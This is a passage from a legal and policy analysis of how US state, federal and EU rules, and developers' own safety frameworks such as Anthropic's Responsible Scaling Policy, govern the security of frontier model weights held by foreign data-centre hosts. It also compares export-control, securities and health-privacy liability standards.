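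One reasonable argument for this design is that a fixed list of measures would quickly become outdated. California had also already tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The drawback for foreign hosting is that these laws put no security duty on the host. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another company was responsible for any harm, and the host would be an obvious company to blame.

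### What "unreleased" leaves out

All three states limit the sentence to "unreleased" model weights, and none defines the word. If the word describes the model, the weights lose this protection when the model launches. The developer would have to describe how it secures a model still in testing, but not how it secures the copies that serve millions of customers from rented data centers. AGORA's text of SB 53 gives this reading some support because it requires developers to publish a model's "release date", which presumably means the day customers get access to it.

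The more natural reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, which then count as released only once the developer publishes them. SB 53 defines "model weight" as a single term, and the adjective most naturally modifies the whole term. The drafters also defined "deploy" to cover making a model available to others, but did not use it here. This reading also fits the law's purpose, since stolen weights are as dangerous when the model is on sale as they were just before launch. The EU's Code likewise uses the word "unreleased" for parameters that it protects until publication or deletion.

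A court would probably prefer this second reading, but a developer defending a thin framework would have a respectable argument for the first.

Even the broader reading leaves gaps at a foreign site, because the sentence covers unauthorised "modification or transfer", which does not clearly include use. If the host's government made technicians run the model for the government's purposes on the machines already hosting it, nobody would have modified or transferred the weights. The drafters seem to have known the difference, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident lists unauthorised access separately.

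It is also unclear whether the sentence covers weights that a developer hands to a foreign partner. The developer authorised the original transfer, so the sentence could apply only to what the partner does next. But the developer could argue that giving the weights to the partner had already released them, even though the public never received them. Mistral's 2024 leak followed a transfer of this kind.

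SB 53 may fill some of these gaps because it also requires the framework to describe how the developer reduces catastrophic risk, which it defines to include risks from "storage" of a model. A developer that concludes its weights could help someone build a biological weapon must explain what it does about that, whether or not the model is on sale. However, the developer itself does the assessment that triggers this duty, and the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

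### What Illinois's auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's framework section, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. That section requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor will have to check whether they did, but doesn't have to judge whether the frameworks were good enough. This is narrower than the Mondaq summary, which describes audits of model risks and mitigations.

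The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over how employees and contractors implement the framework. This requirement is the most likely to bring a host into the audit. If the framework requires every site to follow certain access rules, and a contractor runs the site in Abu Dhabi, the auditor should ask who at the developer ensures that the contractor follows them.

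An auditor may struggle to check the answer in person at the host's building. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and let developers restrict note-taking and copying or require that the review take place at the developer's premises. It did not mention visits to a host's building. A developer can offer such a visit only if its contract with the host allows one, so many audits will probably rely on documents the host has supplied.

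The law protects the auditor's independence fairly well. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so a serious failure at a foreign site may be hard to hide completely.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. Congress is considering a federal version, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte. It is a bill, so developers have no obligations under it. Its text of 22 July 2026 leaves the bill number and committee blank. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

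The bill repeats the duty to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, but requires the framework to cover security for "nonpublic model weights". That wording settles the argument about commercial launches, since weights behind a paid service are not public. The duty would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include well-funded companies with few sales, which can fall below the states' revenue threshold.

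The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, including how they address weight security. These rules could become the first general US standard for protecting weights. The bill would let Commerce require measures against named attackers or specific checks on foreign hosts, or do little more than prescribe the frameworks' headings.

Developers would need an annual audit much like Illinois's, except that the auditor could also demand access to personnel and systems. The largest developers, with three-year revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed verification organisation to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. The June discussion draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire such an organisation, according to the Future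 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The verifier's test is not well suited to weight security. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass that test with weak security at one of its sites, even if better security there would cost almost nothing. A test based on which attackers must be kept out, like RAND's levels, would be easier to apply to a particular site.

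The bill could also displace the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the June draft with Obernolte, says the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets, so the clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new".

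### One data centre under five laws

Suppose a Californian developer earns $1 billion a year, has spent $4 billion on AI in three years and used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model. It serves the model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi. A local company owns the building and employs the guards and repair crews, while the developer holds the encryption keys. Customers in the EU and all three states can use the model, and the developer has signed the EU's Code.

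| Law | What the developer must do about the host | What it may be able to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and the Code | Protect the site adequately: register it, control and inspect physical access, and vet people who could reach the weights, or achieve the same ends another way | Defences against the Emirati state, if it can justify not expecting an attack |
| California SB 53 | Publish its approach to weight security and keep every promise that covers the site | Any mention of the site or its owner |
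| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, in detail | The owner's name, and any measure it never promised |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The same as in California, with a yearly audit | A judgement on whether its promises were good enough |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Follow a framework that meets federal minimum rules, with a yearly audit | Unknown until Commerce writes the rules |

The developer would start with the EU's requirements, because they are the only ones in force that oblige it to find out whether the building is secure. It would need the owner's cooperation to inspect the site and vet the repair crews, and none of these laws compels the owner to cooperate. If the owner refused and the developer could find no adequate substitute, it would have to keep the weights out of that building to comply with Article 55.

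The developer could satisfy California's law with a general passage on encryption and access control that never mentions Abu Dhabi. It could not exempt the site, because its framework has to apply to its frontier models, including the one hosted there. But it could describe weaker measures for rented buildings, and it would comply as long as it followed them.

If a repair technician steals the weights even though the developer kept every promise in its framework, the developer has probably not broken its weight-security duty in any of the three states. In the EU, the theft alone would not prove that the protection was inadequate, but the Commission could ask why one technician was able to defeat it. A developer that skips an inspection it promised in its framework breaks the Californian law even if nobody steals anything, and from January it would break New York's too.

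## Developers' own commitments and the dispute over cloud hosts

California already requires large developers to keep the promises in their published safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois will do the same. The legal requirements at a foreign site therefore depend on how the developer worded its promises. Anthropic made such promises before any of these laws existed and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026).

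In November 2025, Anthropic staff and an outside critic argued in public over whether that policy covered weights in data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They never settled the question, but their argument shows in detail how a security promise can fail once another company holds the weights.

### How a framework becomes a promise

Anthropic's policy consisted of conditional commitments that required certain protections if a model could do something dangerous. The version in force during the dispute was the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached this threshold, it had to apply its "ASL-3 Security Standard" and be "highly protected against most attackers'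 attempts at stealing model weights". If it could not show that it met this standard, it promised to restrict the model and, as a last resort, delete the weights.

The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws.

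Someone reading such a promise for its effect on a host should check several things:

- whether it defines attackers by their employer or by their access
- whether it follows the weights to other companies' sites
- whether the developer promised a result or only particular measures
- who decides what an unclear passage means

Where its Responsible Scaling Policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic said it would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and aim to clarify the text in the next update. It also promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

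### Habryka's argument

The critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Weights are at most as secure as the company hosting them keeps them.
2. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at its own hosts.
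3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models in many regions, so copies of the weights probably sit in many of their ordinary data centres.
4. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude. It might alter the access logs, for example, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
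5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

The argument also assumes that the hosts have espionage teams, or could assemble them. Habryka was much less sure of this, and put the chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of the job at about 50%. But a developer can break a promise to withstand a type of attacker even if no attack ever comes.

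His third and fourth steps rested on inference. He inferred the location of the weights from where customers could buy access, and he thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in its hosts' buildings or access logs that the hosts could not falsify. He also took Anthropic's paper on confidential inference as a sign that ordinary data centres fell short of what the company wanted. The paper is some evidence of that, but a company can publicly recommend measures that it has already obtained through private agreements.

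### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in a note on the post that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He would not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly by email that the policy's May 2025 revision, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concern.

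Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point publicly, saying that the May revision had put the threat out of scope and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from business partners.

The two replies are compatible, but they defend Anthropic in different ways. If the hosts' machines are secure against the hosts' own staff, the definition of an insider hardly matters. But if Anthropic needs the insider exclusion, its statement that it applies ASL-3 everywhere is less reassuring than it seems, because ASL-3 would not protect against the people Habryka was worried about.

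### Who counts as an insider

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes as a "minor revision" in its list of policy versions. About a week later, it announced that ASL-3 protections were in force. Critics suspected that Anthropic had weakened the standard because it could not meet the original, though nobody outside the company could check.

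The exclusion is in a footnote. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights", but it did not define "insider". A repair technician at an Amazon data centre has access, in the ordinary sense, to such systems, so the exclusion applies if the technician is an insider.

Karnofsky thought the wider meaning was natural. He cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorised access pose similar security problems whoever employs them. RAND's report on securing weights gives him a little support, since it describes insider threats at SL3 as "e.g., company employees", so others could count too. But one commenter who searched the report found that almost everywhere else it mentioned only employees.

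Habryka replied that "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors as well. Otherwise, he argued, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive, who would then be an insider, and a theft by that rival would not count against the policy.

The text mostly favours Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and justified the May change by saying that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of theft. Its lower standard, ASL-2, dealt with suppliers and the workforce under separate headings. Anthropic also expressly excluded state programmes that work through "insider compromise", but made no similar exclusion for corporate espionage teams. It could easily have written an exception for theft by a host's staff if it had wanted one.

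The policy's clause on third-party environments also supports him. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", so Anthropic cannot treat a host's building as entirely outside the promise. But the clause does not define an insider, and Karnofsky could answer that the same exclusions apply there too.

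The two men also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that the wide definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that few people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. When Habryka pointed out that the footnote referred to access to *systems*, Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to weights and did not know why Anthropic had worded it differently.

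That concession shifted the dispute from what Anthropic had promised towards whether the hosts' security was good enough. Karnofsky then said he thought the standard covered partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. Habryka thought such protection unlikely.

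The table shows how each reading treats different thieves.

| Who takes the weights | Habryka: insiders work for Anthropic | Footnote read widely: anyone with access to the systems | Karnofsky's later reading: authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with standing access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host technician who can reach the machine but may not read the weights | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
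| Host employee with permission to access the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host technician working for a state that has targeted Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Habryka and Karnofsky ended up agreeing on the second row, so the promise probably covered most of a host's staff. Evidence of whether Anthropic broke it would be in the documentation that the third-party clause required and in the hosts' actual security arrangements, but Anthropic published neither in the exchange. Habryka showed that a violation was plausible, but calling it probable depends on his technical guess about what a team with physical access could do.

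### Whether the weights were in danger

A developer can break a security promise without creating much risk of theft, and Habryka largely accepted that Anthropic had done so. He did not think its choice was especially reckless, and was more concerned about whether the policy meant anything.

Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would decide within the next year that trying to steal model weights was worth the risk. He gave an example in which theft might pay. Suppose 30% of a host's market value depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights raises the chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. The expected loss is 10% of what exposure would cost, so the theft pays only if exposure would cost less than 30% of the company's value.

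The technology executive Max Hodak replied on Twitter that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that companies do not make this kind of calculation. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests for what he thought was a smaller gain. Hodak's argument is more convincing for the typical case. The Volkswagen example shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud, so zero is too low, but it is little help in judging whether 6% is right.

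Commenters also disputed whether a theft would succeed. One described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to prevent Amazon's own staff from accessing customers' machines, and noted that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed it and found no gaps in the relevant claims. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Both claims can be true, because a system can shut out every administrator and still be vulnerable to someone who opens the server.

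Ordinary crime may be a bigger worry than a conspiracy of executives. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, and Anthropic's standard covered these groups. Even if the policy excluded theft by a host's technician, it still covered theft by a criminal who had stolen that technician's password. A developer that relies on the insider exclusion must therefore still consider how well its host protects staff accounts.

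Habryka also worried about the number of hosts. Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude too, and he guessed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than the other two companies' and open to a wider range of attackers. He said he was not at all confident of this.

### When the host is foreign

All three hosts in the dispute were US companies, although some of the data centres were probably abroad, since these companies sell cloud services worldwide. Hodak's argument about prison works well for executives in Seattle but less well for executives in a third country whose government wants the weights, because that government controls the local prosecutors and may have ordered the theft.

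A foreign host also changes how the policy applies. If the host's government specifically targeted Anthropic and forced a technician to copy the weights, version 2.2 excluded the attack regardless of who was right about insiders. A sufficiently skilled state-owned host might have fallen under another exclusion, which covered the small number of non-state groups with state-level backing. Habryka had dismissed that exclusion for Amazon and Google partly because no state would be behind the attack, but that reason would not apply to a state-owned host.

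Anthropic's promise would have covered a private foreign host acting on its own to the same extent as it covered Amazon. So Anthropic promised the least protection against compelled access, the threat that foreign hosting increases most.

Anthropic said it excluded the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is reasonable for a state that already has weapons scientists, but less convincing given that the state could sell its copy or lose it to a group that the model would help. Anthropic planned to protect weights against states under a higher standard, ASL-4, once its models became more dangerous.

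### What Anthropic has promised since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that plan. It no longer lists attackers or includes the clause on third-party environments. Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the insider language. Anthropic removed the disputed passage instead of defining "insider".

Anthropic's main security promise is now that it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It describes these mostly by their components, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", and says that the specifics may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. Some of the old dispute remains, because the new promise requires Anthropic to protect the weights against a host's technicians only if ASL-3 did so in 2025.

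Anthropic has moved security against powerful states to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make novel chemical or biological weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. It says it cannot commit to this alone, because a developer that stops to meet the standard may be overtaken by others with weaker protection. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

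One of the recommendations applies to hosts that compete with their customers. Anthropic writes that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If the United States set up such a regime, Google might no longer be listed as an attacker, but a host in a country outside the regime still would be.

Three parts of the new system could still involve a host. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures, and it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy departures from it. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals include preventing the theft of its models but are "not hard commitments". Anthropic may omit details about the organisations it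 works with from the public reports, so outsiders may not learn which host a weakness concerns.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He was writing about decisions to release models. The criticism is a little too strong for security, where Anthropic did promise not to weaken its existing protections, but outsiders can hold it to that promise only if they know what those protections were.

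Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its summaries, versions 3.1 to 3.3 dealt with capability thresholds, outside review and the company's freedom to pause. None of the summaries mentions hosts or insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic says in version 3.0 of its policy that it handles the specific requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so the policy may not be the right document for a regulator. A lawyer asking whether Anthropic has broken a binding promise about a foreign host should start with those frameworks.

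### How other developers word the promise

Three other developers took different approaches in the frameworks they published in 2025, and each leaves a different gap at a foreign site.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework based security requirements on a model's capability. A model that reached the "High" level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Because these requirements applied to the model, it is natural to read them as covering every copy, including one in a rented data center. But OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

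Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels based on RAND's, which gives outsiders a more definite test. Google owns many of the data centres that run its models, so the question of how to treat a host's staff arises mainly when it puts a model on someone else's premises. Applying the levels there would be a problem, because RAND wrote them for developers to apply to their own systems.

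xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. That wording largely avoids the argument about insiders, because a private cloud company is a non-state actor whether or not its technicians are insiders. It also stops where foreign hosting becomes most difficult, since a host government is a state, and a company that the government owns could be classed either way.

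## What a developer must know or believe about the host

Karnofsky had to judge Anthropic's cloud partners without knowing all the details of their vetting. Developers often have the same problem with a host abroad, because most of what they know about it comes from the host itself. If the host turns out to be insecure, the developer's liability depends on what it was legally expected to find out beforehand.

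Lawmakers have four standards to choose from, and each has a working example somewhere in US law.

| Standard | What the developer must do | What excuses it if the host fails | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensuring security | Make sure the host has the required measures in place | Nothing, if a required measure was missing | BIS's 2025 condition on storing weights, now repealed |
| No knowledge of a violation | Stop, or apply for a licence, once it knows of a violation or a high probability of one | Ignorance, unless it avoided the facts | US export rules |
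| Reasonable belief | Investigate, and reach a belief that the evidence supports | A sound investigation that missed the problem | Securities Act of 1933 |
| Written assurances | Get the host to promise certain protections | The signed promise, unless the developer learned of breaches and did nothing | US health-privacy rules |

As of December 2026, no known statute, bill or policy proposal applies a reasonable-belief test to hosting model weights abroad. Lawmakers who wanted such a test would have to borrow it, most likely from securities law.

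The four standards give developers different incentives to inspect a host. A developer that must ensure security benefits from inspecting, because it can find a missing measure in time to fix it. A developer that needs a reasonable belief that the host is secure has no excuse until it has investigated. But if ignorance or a signed promise excuses the developer, inspecting can hurt it, because finding a problem may remove the excuse.

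### Knowledge in US export law

The export regulations define knowledge in 15 CFR 772.1, which Export Law Blog quotes in full. Knowledge includes positive knowledge that something is true or substantially certain to happen, and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts".

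The same definition covers the phrases "reason to know" and "reason to believe". In export law, "reason to believe" describes a state of mind that makes a company liable. It is easy to confuse with the reasonable-belief standard in securities law, where a reasonable ground to believe is part of a defence.

Suppose a former employee of a host tells a developer that a foreign military intelligence service uses the host's machines. If the developer tells its staff not to investigate, BIS can treat the developer as knowing about that use. If nobody had told the developer, it would probably not count as knowing, even if a few phone calls would have uncovered the arrangement.

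Where a licence requirement depends on knowledge, the developer must also know the relevant fact, such as that the weights are going to a forbidden user. Knowing that the host has poor security does not amount to knowing this. Other licence requirements apply regardless of knowledge. Under a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026, an unlicensed transfer would be a violation whatever the developer believed about the host.

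Export Law Blog, writing about a BIS case against Amplifier Research, pointed out that the definition does not settle when a company knows something. In its guidance to exporters, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS takes the position that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. So if a developer's site engineer sees unexplained visitors in the server hall and tells nobody, the developer may still be held to know about them. BIS says the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations, so a company could contest this position, but it would be risky to count on winning.

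BIS has started to rely on the wider part of the definition of knowledge, which covers awareness of a high probability of a violation. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on such awareness by an exporter, and calls this an escalation. A settlement sets no precedent, so it is still unclear how probable a violation must be before BIS can say that a company knew.

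### Red flags

A red flag is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that an item may be headed for a forbidden user, use or place. If a company encounters no red flags in the normal course of business, BIS lets it rely on what its customer says without verifying it. If there is a red flag, the company has to inquire and then reconsider everything it knows. If it still has concerns, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. A company that goes ahead without resolving a red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge.

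BIS lists 29 examples, mostly about physical goods, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. A few carry over to hosting:

- The customer is reluctant to explain what the product is for. A host might be vague about who else uses the site.
- It declines routine installation or maintenance. A host might refuse the monitoring equipment that the developer installs everywhere else.
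- Nobody can tell who the ultimate owner or user is.
- A new customer's senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, Commerce's main trade blacklist.

One listed example did concern weights. It warned cloud companies about helping foreign customers train models covered by the 2025 control, but it no longer applies to anything because BIS repealed that control. Under another example, a company that knows a foreign party has a blacklisted owner must determine the size of that owner's share. BIS suspended this requirement until 9 November 2026, so a developer whose host has such an owner should check whether it is now in force.

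BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing how they will use a product. A developer that told its engineers never to put concerns about a host in writing would be doing much the same thing, and BIS would usually treat that as an aggravating factor in a penalty case.

### The reasonableness test BIS withdrew

BIS once tried to move its knowledge standard towards reasonable belief. Its *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have treated a company as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not true. BIS called this a clarification because, in its experience, companies already treated a likely fact as a highly probable one.

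Many commenters thought it was a real change, and they seem to have been right. Something with a 55% chance of being true is more likely than not, but few people would call that a high probability. The new test would also have covered a company that honestly missed what a reasonable person would have noticed.

In exchange, BIS offered a safe harbour. A company would check the blacklists, identify and resolve any red flags, and report them to BIS before shipping. If BIS agreed that the red flags were resolved, or said it would not respond, it would not later hold them against the company. The company would lose this protection if it had actually known of the problem or had left something relevant out of its report. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

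The proposal drew 18 comments. Some called the safe harbour too long and complicated, and several predicted that few firms would use it. Others thought a licence application would be simpler and probably faster. BIS dropped the whole proposal in an October 2006 Federal Register notice of the same title because it had concluded that the proposal would neither clarify companies' duties nor make the rules more effective.

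These objections carry less weight for foreign hosting. An exporter of machine parts may make hundreds of shipments a year, but a frontier developer signs a few very large hosting deals and negotiates each for months, which leaves time for a 45-day review. BIS also planned to expect more thorough inquiry from a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. By that reasoning, a developer negotiating for a whole data hall would have to investigate the host thoroughly.

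### The customer checks in the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips keeps the knowledge standard but makes it much harder for suppliers to claim ignorance. A supplier must not provide chips to a foreign data centre that it knows will give companies from China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed the limit, as would five of its 72-chip racks. BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a host cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's capacity between several sites.

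A separate control from 2023 also covers smaller sites. BIS now interprets it as requiring a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 200 H100 chips, all rented to one Chinese company, would therefore need a licence, even though it has only about 3.2 million units, well below the 12 million limit.

To show that it does not know of a forbidden use, the supplier is expected to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to produce them for BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead.

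BIS also considers which companies the data centre's customers serve. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A French company that rents chips in Frankfurt to train a model for a Chinese carmaker would therefore count towards the limit.

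A US developer renting a foreign site is in the same position as the French company. The supplier has to ask the host about its customers, so the host has to ask the developer about the users of its models. If BIS measures access by share of use, a developer running 10,000 B200 chips at the site could cross the limit by devoting about 3.3% of its capacity, equivalent to 334 chips, to Chinese customers.

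A developer that owns chips abroad may have to run the checks itself. WilmerHale notes that the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, with no exception for data centres run by US companies. Suppliers must also tell recipients in writing that changing to a forbidden use requires BIS's authorisation, so a host would find it hard to claim later that it did not know.

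Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that data-centre owners screen customers and their owners, ask what each customer will use the computing for, and track how much each group receives. A developer can ask its host for these records, and a host with US chips has good reason to keep them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved companies, so in Abu Dhabi the government may have asked for information as well.

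These records show who is renting the chips. They may reveal little about whether a technician could copy the weights.

### If the presumption covered weights

BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a measure on "chips and servers". The rule does not control model weights. If a host refuses to answer a developer's questions and the developer sends it weights anyway, the rule does not presume that the developer knows anything. But BIS could write a similar presumption for weights, which would change the developer's position considerably.

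At present, a developer that sees no red flags can rely on what its host tells it. Under the presumption, it would need enough information about who could access the weights before sending them. If the host did not provide that information, the developer would have to get it another way, obtain a licence or withhold the weights. It would probably have to ask again for each new model, since sending each one is a separate transfer.

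The presumption would be hardest on hosts that cannot answer. A government that secretly orders a host to open its machines may also forbid the host to mention the order. An honest host would then have to decline the question, and the developer would be presumed to know of a violation. A dishonest host could deny that the order existed. Among hosts under such orders, the rule would therefore exclude more honest ones than dishonest ones. It would still have some value, because a host that cannot discuss its government's orders is a risky place for weights even when it is honest.

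BIS would also need to decide what the developer is presumed to know. The chip rule bars certain companies from receiving more than a certain amount of computing. A rule for weights might bar access by anyone a Chinese company owns or controls. Without such a prohibition, the presumption would have no effect, because having a careless host is not an export violation.

### Reasonable investigation in securities law

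The Securities Act deals with a similar problem of relying on someone else's information. A company that sells shares or bonds to the public files a registration statement describing its business. If the statement is materially false, investors can sue the company and the underwriters, the banks that sold the securities.

The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. An underwriter can defend itself under 15 U.S.C. 77k by proving that, after "reasonable investigation", it had "reasonable ground to believe and did believe" that the statement was true. The Act requires the care of a prudent person managing their own property.

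If lawmakers applied this to hosting, the host would resemble the company issuing the securities and the developer would resemble the underwriter. The developer would have to prove that it investigated, that it believed the host was secure, and that the evidence justified the belief. It would not meet this standard if its own security team privately thought the site was unsafe, even with extensive documentation, or if it sincerely trusted the host but never investigated.

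Underwriters don't have to investigate the parts of a statement that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts. They need only show that they did not believe those parts were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. A developer would want the same treatment for a security certificate from an independent auditor.

*In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a 2004 decision by a federal court in New York, shows the limits of that reliance. Banks that had sold bonds for WorldCom, a telecoms company that was hiding billions of dollars of costs, argued that they had relied on audited accounts. But WorldCom had reported spending about 43% of its revenue on using other companies' lines, compared with about 47% at AT&T and 53% at Sprint. Judge Denise Cote held that a jury could find this difference large enough to require the banks to investigate, even though an auditor had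 approved the figures. The banks settled before a jury decided the question.

The warning in *WorldCom* came from comparing the company with its competitors, and a developer could compare hosts in the same way. If one host charges far less than others for supposedly the same guards, escorts and background checks, a prudent developer would ask how it can charge so little.

### Satisfactory assurances in health privacy

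US health-privacy rules require much less investigation. Under 45 CFR 164.502(e), a hospital may give patient data to a contractor once it has "satisfactory assurance" that the contractor will safeguard the data. This assurance is normally a written contract in which the contractor promises, among other things, to use the data only as agreed, report unauthorised disclosures, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible.

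The hospital does not have to inspect the contractor. But if the hospital learns of a pattern of conduct that seriously breaches the contract, it must take reasonable steps to stop that conduct. If those steps fail, it must end the contract where feasible.

The rules also apply to cloud hosting. The US health department treats a cloud company as a contractor of this kind even if it stores only encrypted data and has no decryption key. The department allows hospitals to store data abroad but expects them to consider the location when they assess risks. In 2016, Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle an investigation which found, among other problems, that it had stored the data of more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without the required contract.

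This approach is cheap and easy to check, and it works fairly well in the United States because the contractor also answers to the government. The health department can fine a cloud company in Virginia directly. It would have much more trouble fining a host owned by a foreign state, so a developer relying on assurances abroad may have little way to enforce them. The developer also couldn't verify that the host had destroyed the weights at the end of the contract, as promised.

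The health department itself has doubted that contracts alone are enough, and in January 2025 it proposed requiring hospitals to obtain written verification of their contractors' technical safeguards at least once a year.

### SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements

California's SB 53 comes closest to applying a reasonableness test to what a developer says about a host. It bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they follow their published frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

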